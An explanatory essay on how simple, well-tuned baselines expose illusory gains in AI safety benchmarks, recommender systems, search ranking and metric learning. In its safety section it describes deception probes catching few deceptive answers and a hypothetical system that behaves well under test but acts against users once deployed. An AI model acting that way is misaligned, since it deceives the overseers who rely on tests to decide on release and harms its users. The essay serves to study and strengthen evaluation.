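# When Simple Baselines Expose Weak AI Safety Benchmarks

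## What a baseline is and what it can show

A baseline is a method that researchers run alongside a new one to see what score they could get without the new idea. Machine learning depends on such comparisons because most of its claims are numbers on a shared test, such as the percentage of photographs a system labels correctly or a two-point improvement over the previous best. If a method that took an afternoon to write gets the same score, the two points did not come from the new idea. AI safety researchers, who work to prevent harm from AI systems, now report much of their progress as scores for truthfulness, refusing dangerous requests and detecting deception. In several of these areas, simple baselines have matched or beaten the published methods. An illusory gain is an improvement that disappears once someone makes the comparison or the test fair.

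A benchmark is a shared test, with a fixed set of items and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models or methods. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored contests in speech recognition and machine translation with public training data, enrolled competitors and a scoring referee. The method has hardly changed since. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) summarises it as splitting the data in two, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking models on the test part. Safety benchmarks use the same method but change what counts as better. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-5 is more coherent than GPT-2 but may be worse by a safety standard,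 because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

### A worked example and its numbers

Suppose a team wants to build a detector for a chatbot's dishonest answers. It collects 10,000 answers, labels each one honest or dishonest, and divides them into a training set of 8,000, a validation set of 1,000 and a test set of 1,000. The team fits the detector on the training set and uses the validation set to choose between versions of it, especially versions with different hyperparameters. These are settings fixed before training, such as which of the chatbot's 40 layers to read. If the team tries 50 combinations of settings, its search budget is 50. It uses the test set only at the end, because choosing the version that does best on the test set would partly fit the detector to those items.

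The detector has two parts. The first is an encoder, a network that the team trained at some expense. It turns the chatbot's activations (the numbers the chatbot computes internally while writing) into a list of features. The second is a small classifier that turns those features into a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The team flags every answer that scores above a threshold.

Of the 1,000 test answers, 700 are dishonest and 300 honest. The detector flags 575, of which 525 are dishonest. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 525 out of 575, or 0.91. Recall, the share of dishonest answers that the detector catches, is 525 out of 700, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.82. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a recall of 1 with a precision of 0.1 gives an F1 of only 0.18. The formula does not use the 250 honest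 answers that the detector correctly left unflagged.

Unlike these three figures, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Google's *ROC and AUC* defines it as the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. The test set contains 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of one dishonest and one honest answer. If the detector gives the dishonest answer the higher score in 180,600 of them, its AUROC is 0.86. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

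The team uses an older detector as its baseline, with an F1 of 0.74 and an AUROC of 0.78, and reports a gain of eight points on both.

### Five baselines for one detector

The simplest check is a constant baseline, a policy that gives the same answer to every item. Flagging all 1,000 answers, without using their content, has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.82. That equals the new detector's score and is well above the older detector's. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and judges whether they are unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" earns an F1 of 0.690 there, more than five of the 21 models with valid output, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, has a similar weakness when one class is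 rare. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a tumour classifier is right in 470 of 477 cases. A policy of never reporting a tumour would be right in 458 of them (96%) but would find no tumours.

Other metrics do not have this problem. Balanced accuracy averages the share of dishonest answers caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so the detector gets 0.79 and the constant policy 0.5. The constant policy's AUROC is also 0.5, because every pair of honest and dishonest answers is tied. So AUROC is the metric to use for the other baselines.

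A tuned baseline is an older or simpler method whose settings someone has searched as carefully as those of the new one. The team's older detector is a probe, a small classifier that works directly on the activations, without an encoder. The team ran it once, at its default settings, after weeks of adjusting its own detector. Suppose a sceptic now tries 50 combinations of layer and training settings on the validation set, runs the best one once on the test set, and finds that the probe's AUROC rises from 0.78 to 0.86. The new detector's apparent gain then came from a difference in tuning effort. Comparisons of this kind overturned much of the literature on recommender systems. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021) found that simpler methods could outperform 11 of 12 neural ones in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*.

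A blind baseline lacks information that the task should require. In this example, it could be a classifier that reads only the question put to the chatbot, not the answer or the activations. If the task does require that missing information, the classifier should do little better than guessing. But suppose the team got most of its dishonest answers by asking the chatbot to play a salesman, and most of its honest ones from a quiz. The word "customer" in the question would then be a surface cue, a feature of the wording that predicts the label without bearing on honesty, and the blind classifier might also reach 0.86.

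The random control is the same method with its learned parts replaced by random ones. The sceptic sets the encoder's weights to random numbers and retrains only the small classifier on top. This control can score well because a random encoder scrambles the activations without necessarily destroying the information in them, and the classifier can often recover enough of it. If the AUROC is still 0.86, training the encoder added nothing to the score.

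The last baseline is an easy alternative that someone with the same problem would try first. Here, that means showing a general-purpose model the question and the answer and asking it how likely the answer is to be dishonest, from 0 to 100. The strength of this baseline depends heavily on the model used. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues list 18 general models from 2024 and 2025 whose balanced accuracy ranges from 0.51, barely above guessing, to 0.85. Picking a weak judge for the comparison therefore creates the same problem as leaving a probe untuned.

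When scores rank models rather than detectors, general capability is another possible explanation for the results. Suppose another group uses the same questions to rank chatbots by honesty. A chatbot that knows more makes fewer false statements, so if the labellers count mistakes as lies, the ranking will largely reflect knowledge. Researchers can check for this by comparing safety scores with ordinary test scores across many models. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites work by Ren and colleagues in which many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation can also depend on the metric. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.71 between R-Judge balanced accuracy and a multiple-choice knowledge exam, but only 0.16 when they used the share of harmless records that models cleared. A high correlation does not prove that the safety score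 measures only capability, since more capable models may really be safer in some respects. It does mean that the score can rise without anyone working on safety.

### One number, three conclusions

A baseline that performs well can support three conclusions: the new method adds nothing, the test does not measure what it is meant to, or the metric rewards the wrong behaviour. People often confuse these conclusions, and the baseline's score alone is not enough to tell which apply.

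When the tuned probe matches the new detector's AUROC of 0.86, the natural conclusion is that the encoder adds nothing, at least on these items. This result is no evidence against the test, because the probe had access to everything the new detector had. The question-only classifier's 0.86 does count against the test, because that classifier cannot tell an honest answer from a dishonest answer to the same question. Its score also undermines the comparison between the probe and the encoder. Both may have been picking up the word "customer", and if so, their tie doesn't show which of them detects dishonesty better.

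The same baseline model can support either conclusion, depending on what input it gets. If a general-purpose model sees the whole exchange and reaches an AUROC of 0.86, then prompting such a model can replace the detector on this test. If it reaches 0.86 without seeing the answer, then the labels can be predicted from the questions alone.

The constant policy's F1 of 0.82 supports only the criticism of the metric. The questions may still be well chosen and the labels correct. On the same test set, the detector scores 29 points higher than the policy when balanced accuracy replaces F1.

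In psychology and education, the attribute a score should track is called a construct. A score that no longer tracks it, which is the complaint about this test, has "lost 'construct validity'", in the words of *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). Wang and colleagues add that validity belongs to a particular use of a score, not to the test itself. The leaky questions might still be suitable for comparing how often two chatbots lie when both get the same questions, even though they cannot show that a detector recognises dishonesty.

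### What a match leaves open

A detector may still recognise dishonesty even if the blind classifier matches its score, because the test cannot distinguish a detector that recognises dishonesty from one that recognises salesmen. A better test, such as one with honest and dishonest answers to identical questions, could distinguish them. The tie with the general-purpose judge is also limited evidence against the detector. The case for reading activations rests largely on the possibility that future models will lie without leaving any trace in the text, and a test whose lies are plain to any reader provides little evidence about that situation.

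A cue in the data also does not prove that models trained on that data relied on the cue. The best evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained a model on SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, and showed it only the hypothesis. It was right 70% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among the three labels. The same model with both sentences got 91%. To test whether most of that accuracy came from cues in the hypothesis, they took 600 examples, half from SNLI and half from a related dataset, that a model without the context (in SNLI, the premise) or a crude word-counting model had labelled correctly. They then rewrote the context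 so that the right label changed. A model that relied on the cue would have kept its old answer, but theirs gave the new correct label 75% to 90% of the time in seven of the eight kinds of edit. In the eighth, where a neutral pair became an implication, it did so only 42% of the time. They call blind baselines "agnostic warning signs", which seems about right.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) report less reassuring results in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They automated the check by swapping in a premise from an unrelated example and counting how often the model changed its answer. Across ten datasets, reliance on cues depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 relied less on the full input as its prompt included more worked examples, even though its accuracy rose. A model's score can therefore rise while it relies more on the cue, and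 only a direct test of the model will show this.

A blind baseline's failure doesn't show that the test is sound either, because it rules out only the cues that this particular classifier could find. Whether a baseline "matches" a detector also depends on sampling error. The invented detector is right on 775 of 1,000 answers, with a sampling error of about 2.6 percentage points either way. With 100 test answers, the error would be about eight points, as large as the gain the team reported. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

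### Why a false gain costs more in safety

If a shop's new recommender is no better than the old one, the shop has wasted some engineering time, and a live trial will show this in clicks and sales. A safety score, however, may be part of the reason a company releases a model. In August 2025 the AI company xAI published its *Risk Management Framework*. A critical LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes the framework's misalignment criterion for deployment, which was a dishonesty rate below one in two on a single benchmark, MASK. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a MASK item to illustrate a doubt about labels. When a prompt puts a model in a fictional scene that encourages lying, it is unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or playing the part it was given. xAI's later policy, the *Frontier Artificial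 Intelligence Framework* (2026), makes evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use". When a benchmark informs such a decision, a surface cue or a badly chosen metric can lead a company to release a model.

The failures that matter may also be too rare to appear in the test. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes on data unlike their training data and reported AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.72, all better than guessing. When the threshold was set so that 1% of honest answers raised an alarm, the probes caught 2% to 8% of the deceptive ones. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, 100 of them deceptive. At those rates, a monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch two to eight of the deceptive answers.

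The failure may also be hidden. Smith and colleagues describe a system that feigns helpfulness during testing and acts against its users once deployed. When a recommender's benchmark is misleading, people eventually see bad results in use and correct it. They would see no such results from a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test until it had already done harm, and a detector that had learned to recognise salesmen would not warn them.

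## Recommendation and search: new methods against well-tuned old ones

Research on search engines and recommender systems provides the most complete record of illusory gains. Researchers in both fields test on public data with fixed metrics, so an outsider can rerun an old method beside a new one years later and check how much of the reported improvement was real.

### Ten years of search research

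In ad hoc retrieval, the standard problem in search research, a system gets a fixed collection of documents and a new query, and has to rank the documents so that the relevant ones come first. Many groups test on collections from TREC, a long-running series of evaluation contests. A common score is mean average precision (MAP), which takes the precision of the list down to each relevant document, averages these values for each query, and then averages over all queries. If a query has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1 and 2/4, and their average is 0.75.

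Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, collected the scores reported at two leading conferences, SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and CIKM from 2004 to 2008. The survey covered 108 papers, according to *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a short workshop paper on it by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues. Researchers claimed significant improvements in many of them, yet scores on the ad hoc collections did not trend upward over the decade. Only three papers contained a result above the best automatic entry in the original contest, although the contest teams had worked without hindsight. Terrier, a publicly available search system, had a MAP of 0.248 on one of the collections, and only four results published since its release in 2005 were higher.

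Improvements can fail to accumulate in this way because each team mostly measures its technique against its own baseline. Suppose one team raises its system's score from 0.19 to 0.21, and another goes from 0.18 to 0.20. Both gains may be statistically significant, but anyone who downloads Terrier starts with a higher score. The problem was hard to notice because the 108 papers used 83 different test collections, which researchers had made by splitting and combining 11 originals. The survey was able to detect progress, since it found that scores on a 2003 web search task rose over the years.

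### The recommendation task and its simple rivals

A recommender starts from a mostly empty table with a row for each user and a column for each item. In top-n recommendation, the system ranks the items that a user has not yet chosen. To test it, researchers hide some of the user's choices and check whether those choices appear near the top of the list. Recall at 20, for example, is the share of hidden choices that appear in the first 20 places. In rating prediction, the system guesses how many stars a user will give an item. The usual score is root mean square error (RMSE), where lower is better.

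The crudest method recommends the most popular items to everyone. Nearest-neighbour methods, which date from the 1990s, recommend items similar to those the user already has, or items that similar users chose. Two items count as similar if many of the same people chose both:

similarity = (users who chose both) / (√(users who chose the first) × √(users who chose the second) + h)

The number h is called the shrink term. Suppose 4 people watched one film, 9 watched another, and 3 watched both. With h at zero, the similarity is 3 / (2 × 3), or 0.5. Two films with 400 and 900 viewers, 300 of them shared, also get 0.5, although the evidence for their similarity is much stronger. Setting h to 6 lowers the similarity of the first pair to 0.25 but leaves that of the second at about 0.495. Even a method this simple needs tuning, because the best value of h depends on the data, and so does the best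 neighbourhood size, which is the number of similar items or users the method uses.

A close relative, RP3β, ranks items by how often a random walk would reach them, with a correction for popularity. The walk goes from the user to one of their items, then to another user who chose it, and then to one of that user's items. Linear models such as SLIM and EASE score an item by a weighted sum over the items the user already has, with weights learned from the data. Matrix factorization gives every user and item a short list of numbers, called a vector. It predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying their two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives the inner product. From about 2015, researchers published many neural networks meant to replace or extend these methods.

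### Twelve neural recommenders

To find out how much the networks had added, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched the proceedings of six conferences from 2015 to 2018. Searching this way guarded against picking easy targets, and it turned up 26 papers proposing a neural method for top-n recommendation. They counted a paper as reproducible if its code ran and at least one of its datasets was available. If something was missing, they wrote to the paper's authors and waited 30 days. Twelve papers were reproducible, and they received no reply about 10 of the other 14.

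They then repeated each paper's experiment with its own data and metrics, and added a common set of older methods. They tuned every baseline with a Bayesian search that tried 50 settings, choosing the first 15 at random and each later one based on the results so far. Fitting all the models, about 41,000, took 253 days of computing on one machine. Simple methods, such as nearest neighbours, outperformed 8 of the 12 neural ones. The count rose to 11 when the team included linear models and matrix factorization. The exception, Mult-VAE, beat every baseline on only one dataset.

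*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019), an earlier and smaller study, reported different counts. It covered four of the conferences, found 18 relevant papers of which 7 were reproducible, and tried 35 settings per baseline. Simple methods could often outperform six of the seven reproducible methods. The later study added IJCAI (seven relevant papers, five reproducible) and WSDM (one relevant paper, not reproducible), bringing the totals to 26 relevant papers and 12 reproducible ones.

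A field can appear to advance while its new methods still do worse than older ones. CDL (2015) and CVAE (2017) recommend scientific papers using both the users' libraries and the papers' content. With ten known choices per user, CDL had a recall at 50 of 0.058 on one dataset, and CVAE improved this to 0.081. But CDL was a weak baseline, since a nearest-neighbour method that just recommends papers with similar content had a recall of 0.199.

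Another network, CMN, led in every comparison its inventors published, including one with a nearest-neighbour method that had no shrink term. On Epinions, a dataset of product reviews, CMN placed the user's hidden choice in the top five 42% of the time, well above the tuned nearest-neighbour methods. Recommending the most popular items to everyone, which the inventors had not tried, did so 54% of the time.

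A method counted as outperformed did not necessarily lose in every test. CDL and CVAE were both ahead on a very sparse version of the data, with only one known choice per user. A network may therefore still help in some niches, but the result doesn't support the inventors' general claims of progress.

### Was the comparison fair to the networks?

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran a fresh search for the best settings of every baseline, but for 11 of the 12 networks they kept the settings that the inventors had published. This could favour the baselines, just as the uneven tuning they criticised could favour the networks. They defend the choice by saying that the inventors had already tuned those settings on the same datasets with the same metrics, so both sides had been fitted to the test. They did run a new search for the twelfth network, SpectralCF, because the supplied split between training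 and test data was far from random. With a random split, SpectralCF did worse than recommending popular items.

The defence is reasonable, but it assumes that the inventors tuned their own methods well. In the 2019 paper, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues left checking this to future work. Training time is one obvious obstacle. One of the networks, DMF, took almost five days to train on a dataset of a million film ratings, while a matrix factorization model that beat it on every measure took four minutes. Running 50 tuning trials of DMF on the same machine would have taken about eight months.

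*A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) tested this objection directly on a later network, DGCF. With the single group of settings that its inventors supplied, DGCF had a recall at 20 of 0.133 on Gowalla, a dataset of places that users visited. Settings that other researchers had found by a systematic search raised it to about 0.173, while RP3β, the random-walk method, had 0.183. The objection therefore has some force, since tuning shrank the gap to about a fifth of its size. But the order did not change on this dataset or on the two others in the test, and RP3β's score on Gowalla was also higher than the 0.179 that DGCF's inventors had originally published. Tuning the networks afresh would probably narrow some of the margins in the 2021 study as well, and might reverse a few of the closer ones.

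### MovieLens and the Netflix Prize

In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) examined how well the old baselines could perform on a single benchmark, MovieLens 10M, which contains ten million film ratings. Over five years, researchers had published new methods with steadily lower error on it, all well ahead of matrix factorization.

Two of the published baseline scores already gave reason for caution. Both were for essentially the same method under different names: matrix factorization trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the vectors in small steps to reduce the error. One group had measured an RMSE of 0.8256 and another 0.803. This difference of about 0.023 came only from how each group had set up the method, and it was larger than the 0.018 gap between the 2013 entry in the series and the best one of 2017.

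Rendle and colleagues then ran matrix factorization themselves, along with its Bayesian version, which averages over many plausible sets of vectors instead of using just one.

| Method | RMSE in earlier papers | RMSE from Rendle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, gradient descent | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorization, Bayesian | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| MRMA, the best newer method | 0.7634 | not rerun |

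The Bayesian version thus beat every newer published result, although its lead of 0.0001 over MRMA is a tie for any practical purpose. Even a tie is damaging, because the earlier papers had put the same baseline 0.056 behind. The gradient-descent version beat several of the newer methods but not all. The team lowered the error to 0.7485 by adding techniques about a decade old, such as using the date of each rating and the list of films a user had rated. That figure is less suitable for comparing methods, because those models had information that plain matrix factorization does not use.

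The papers had followed the usual rules. The benchmark had a clear protocol, code was available, and many of the papers reported standard deviations small enough to make the differences statistically significant. But a standard deviation only measures how much results vary within one setup, and a poor setup will give similarly poor results on every run.

The Netflix Prize shows how much work it can take to set up a method well. In 2006 Netflix offered a prize to the first team that cut the RMSE of its recommender by 10%, from 0.9514, and winning took about three years. Matrix factorization looked promising from the start, but entrants took a long time to learn how well it could perform. An early version that attracted attention had an error of about 0.93. Later teams reported errors from 0.9094 down to 0.8985 with the plain model. The early result was measured on slightly harder data, which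 accounts for about 0.007 of the difference, so running the same method better reduced the error by more than 0.02. By comparison, the leading teams, with all their methods combined, gained about 0.01 between the progress prizes of 2007 and 2008.

Netflix Prize contestants kept returning to the old method because the prize went to the lowest error, regardless of how they achieved it. MovieLens had no such prize, and its baselines stayed poor for years. The contestants' ranking of methods also held on MovieLens, which is good evidence that their results reflected the methods themselves.

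A baseline can also look weak because it was implemented badly. In *Revisiting BPR*, Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues (2024) examined open-source implementations of BPR, a form of matrix factorization that researchers often use as a baseline. Some lacked features of the original and performed up to 50% worse. After careful tuning, BPR beat Mult-VAE, the one network that still beat the baselines in the 2021 study, by 10% on a dataset of listening histories. The researchers credit Ferrari Dacrema's work with starting the line of reproducibility research that their paper continues.

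### Can a network replace the inner product?

The most influential of the 12 networks was neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which became the baseline for most later neural recommenders. "Neural Collaborative Filtering" (2017) argued that the inner product in matrix factorization is too rigid because it only multiplies matching entries and adds them up. NCF replaced it with a neural network that could in principle learn any way of combining a user's vector with an item's, including the inner product itself.

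When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tested the strongest version of the network, nearest-neighbour methods beat it on every measure for one of the two datasets. On the other dataset, the network beat nearest neighbours but did no better than the linear models and matrix factorization. This was even though the original code favoured the network by using the test data to decide when to stop training. Training the network on a million film ratings took four hours, while EASE was more accurate after about 12 seconds.

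Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite later experiments by Rendle and others, who confirmed that NCF does not consistently outperform simple methods and looked into why. They found that learning an inner product is not trivial for this kind of network. The layers of a standard network compute weighted sums of their inputs and apply a nonlinear function to the results. They never multiply one input by another, so the network has to learn to approximate multiplication from examples. The network is more flexible than matrix factorization, but it needs data to learn an operation that matrix factorization has built in.

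Once researchers accepted NCF as the state of the art, they treated new networks that beat it as progress and stopped comparing them with the older methods.

### The pattern returns

By 2020, one of the more active areas was intent-aware recommendation, which uses a network to infer why someone is using a service, for instance to buy a present or just to browse. Shehzad and colleagues repeated the earlier procedure there. From 88 articles, they kept the 13 that were recent, proposed a top-n method and had appeared in a leading conference or journal. They got the code for five of the 13 to run, or 38%, almost the same share as in 2019. They tried 35 to 50 settings for each traditional method, and each of the five networks was less accurate than at least one traditional method.

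The two newest networks follow the same pattern as CDL and CVAE. On Gowalla, recall at 20 was 0.189 for DCCF (2023) and 0.206 for BIGCF (2024), compared with 0.235 for tuned nearest neighbours and 0.245 for RP3β. The BIGCF paper compared its network with 15 other methods, and for most of those that were also in the DCCF paper, it reported exactly the same scores.

Those scores came from a restricted comparison. The DCCF paper fixed the length of the user and item vectors at 32 for every baseline, and the paper on another network, KGIN, used 64 for all methods "for a fair comparison". But the best length differs from method to method, so a common value can handicap some of them badly. One of KGIN's datasets also had a leak, because the same choices appeared in both the training and the test data for 17,290 of 23,566 users. On the largest dataset, KGIN took almost 33 hours to train, while nearest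 neighbours took less than three minutes and were more accurate.

Five papers from one specialty are a small sample, and the conclusion is only about accuracy. One of the networks, IDS4NR, recommended a much wider range of films than any of the traditional methods, which a film service might prefer. Shehzad and colleagues also cite a study of graph-based recommenders in which complex models did beat extensively tuned baselines. The evidence shows that papers with inadequate baselines were still getting into the best conferences years after two well-known warnings, but it doesn't establish that neural recommenders never work.

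### When the neural gain was real

Search researchers had a similar argument, but it ended differently. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin (2018) complained that almost ten years after Armstrong's survey, researchers were still using poor comparisons to present neural rankers as advances. He tested two recent papers, which he did not name, against an old method on Robust04, a TREC collection from 2004 with 250 queries. The old method combined BM25, a formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, with RM3, which adds words from the top documents of a first search to the query and searches again.

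In one paper, the best neural model had an average precision of 0.2971, compared with 0.2865 for the strongest traditional baseline. Lin's tuned version of the old method scored 0.2973. In the other paper, the best of several neural models scored 0.272, well above the paper's own BM25 score of 0.238. Lin got 0.2528 from BM25 alone and 0.2991 after adding RM3. The best entry in the 2004 contest scored 0.3331, higher than all of these.

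Lin considered the reply that a neural model could be added to a stronger baseline and improve that too. He pointed out that Armstrong and colleagues had already examined this idea and found that techniques that helped a weak system often did little for a strong one. Lin acknowledged that two examples prove nothing about the field as a whole, but broader tests followed. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey that Lin co-wrote, describes a comparison of several prominent neural rankers with tuned keyword search on the same collection, in which most of the neural rankers could not beat keyword search. Another team got the same result with more models and separate code.

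By then Lin had changed his mind about the neural approach because of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *The neural hype, justified!* (2021) is subtitled "a recantation" and belongs to the December 2019 issue of the newsletter that carried the original complaint. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) says that everything changed "nearly overnight" with BERT. The recantation was only partial in effect, since this survey still upholds the verdict on earlier neural rankers.

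BERT's gain was larger than the earlier ones and appeared in tougher comparisons. BERT-based rankers were soon the best on Robust04, where older networks had failed against tuned keyword search, and they led the public rankings on MS MARCO, a large shared benchmark, by a wide margin. A team that enters a public ranking can't choose its competitors or leave them untuned, and a few missed settings are unlikely to explain a wide margin.

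There was also reason to expect the improvement. Lin's doubts were about search without large amounts of training data, such as the click records that search companies keep. A network trained from scratch can learn little about language from 250 queries, but BERT had already learned a great deal from ordinary text, so it could do well despite the shortage that had held the earlier networks back. Lin was right about the models he tested, but his comparisons could not show how a differently trained model would perform.

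## Metric learning: unequal comparisons and tuning on the test set

Almost every metric learning method starts, as the BERT-based rankers did, from a network already trained on other data. Researchers have often credited a new technique with accuracy gains that came from a better starting network. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined papers from the previous four years, which had often claimed more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, and found that the actual improvements were "marginal at best".

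### Pairs and triplets

A metric learning system turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images of the same class lie close together and images of different classes lie far apart. Image search and face verification use these embeddings. Researchers test the network on classes that were not in its training data. On CUB200, for example, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, they train on the first 100 species and test on the rest. The other standard datasets are Cars196, with 196 car models, and Stanford Online Products, with about 120,000 photographs of 22,634 eBay items. The usual score is Precision@1, also called Recall@1, which is the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

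Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the embeddings are from the desired arrangement. The contrastive loss, from 2006, works on pairs:

contrastive loss = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

Here d_p is the distance between two images of the same class, d_n is the distance between two images of different classes, and the brackets turn any negative value into zero. The loss disappears once the first pair is closer than m_pos and the second is further apart than m_neg. The triplet loss compares two distances from the same image, the anchor:

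triplet loss = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

The anchor should be closer to an image of its own class (at distance d_ap) than to one of another class (at d_an), by at least the margin m. If d_ap is 0.5 and d_an is 0.7, a margin of 0.1 gives a loss of zero, so the network learns nothing from this triplet. A margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.8, so training keeps changing the distances. Because many random triplets give zero loss, researchers also design miners, procedures for picking informative pairs or triplets.

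### Points that did not come from the loss

The backbone is the network that produces the embedding, and researchers usually pretrain it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Musgrave and colleagues measured three common backbones on CUB200 before any metric learning. GoogLeNet had a Precision@1 of 41.1%, ResNet-50 had 48.7% and BN-Inception had 51.1%. A team that switched from GoogLeNet to BN-Inception therefore started ten percentage points ahead, whatever loss function it used.

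*Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (Wu, Manmatha and colleagues, 2017) benefited from such a change. It proposed the margin loss, a variant of the contrastive loss with a learned threshold, and ran it on ResNet-50. The results tables compared it with the published scores of rival methods that used older backbones. The paper named ResNet-50 in its description of the experiments, but the tables didn't list backbones. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) adds a backbone column and uses the table as an example of a bad comparison.

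An earlier rerun shows how much the backbone mattered. In *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*, Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019) tested 12 methods under common conditions. The published scores on Cars196 were 79.6% for the margin loss and 71.1% for N-pairs, a loss from 2016. With the same backbone and embedding size, the margin loss scored 70.4% and N-pairs scored 71.2%.

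Embedding size also varied, from 64 numbers per image in some papers to 512 in others, and longer embeddings tend to score higher. Fehérvári and colleagues reproduced the published results of one method, Ranked List Loss, with 512 numbers, but the method performed far worse when they cut the embedding to 64 and removed some extra tuning steps.

Other advantages appeared only in the code. Most papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but Musgrave and colleagues found that the official code for some recent papers used a more elaborate method that helps reduce overfitting. The code for a 2019 paper also froze some of the backbone's parameters during training. The paper did not mention this step, which improved results on CUB200 by two points according to a comment in the code. Many claimed improvements were only a few points, and most papers gave no confidence intervals.

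Most papers also had no validation set. Researchers trained on half of the classes, checked the test score on the other half at regular intervals, and reported the best result. Suppose a model's test score varies randomly between checkpoints with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of 20 independent checkpoints would be almost a full point above the average by luck. Successive checkpoints resemble each other, so the actual inflation is probably smaller, but each hyperparameter setting a team compares on the test set adds another chance of a high score by luck.

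### A baseline that papers copied for years

Many of the largest claims relied on comparisons with the contrastive and triplet losses, and some of the low scores for these losses seem to come from a single paper. *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding* (Song, Xiang and colleagues, 2015), which appeared at a 2016 conference, introduced the lifted structure loss. Its implementation of the contrastive loss divided a batch of 128 images into 64 separate pairs, of the 8,128 possible, and its implementation of the triplet loss divided 120 images into 40 triplets. The new loss used every pair in the batch. The comparison was meant to show the value of doing so, but it did not show how well the older losses could perform if they also used more of the batch.

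Song and colleagues set the triplet margin to 1, whereas Musgrave and colleagues found that the best value is usually around 0.1. These values may not be on quite the same scale, because Musgrave and colleagues rescaled every embedding to length 1, and Fehérvári and colleagues list Song and colleagues' method, the lifted structure network, among the methods that skip this step.

Later researchers mostly cited the low scores instead of running the losses themselves. *Contrastive Bayesian Analysis for Deep Metric Learning* (2022) lists the contrastive loss at 26.4% on CUB200 and 21.7% on Cars196, citing the 2016 paper. A pretrained GoogLeNet gets 41.1% and 33.9% without any metric learning, so if the cited scores were a fair measure of the contrastive loss, training with it would have made the network much worse. Anyone who ran this baseline should have realized that something was wrong. The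 2022 paper's table also lists a score of 66.8% on CUB200 for a 2019 method that adds a term to the contrastive loss and uses a newer backbone.

A low baseline inflates relative gains. A new loss that reached 60% on CUB200 would be a 127% improvement over a baseline of 26.4%. Musgrave and colleagues found many claims of improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss.

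### Scores that hide the differences

Many papers also reported normalized mutual information (NMI). Researchers sort the test embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes, then measure how much an image's cluster reveals about its class, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Musgrave and colleagues found that a GoogLeNet with random weights had an NMI of 23.6% on CUB200 but 81.2% on Stanford Online Products.

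The score is high mostly because the classes are so small and numerous. The products test set has 60,502 images in 11,316 classes, or about 5.3 per class. Identifying one class out of 11,316 takes 13.5 bits of information. Suppose someone sorts the images into 11,316 equal clusters at random. Each cluster holds about five images, so knowing an image's cluster narrows its class to about five possibilities, and choosing among those takes only 2.4 bits. The random clustering has therefore supplied the other 11.1 bits, or 82% of the total.

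NMI also depends on how researchers do the clustering. *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (Roth, Milbich and colleagues, 2020) reports an NMI of 58.6% on the same dataset for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. That is well below the 80.8% that Musgrave and colleagues got from a ResNet-50 with random weights, probably because the two teams clustered differently.

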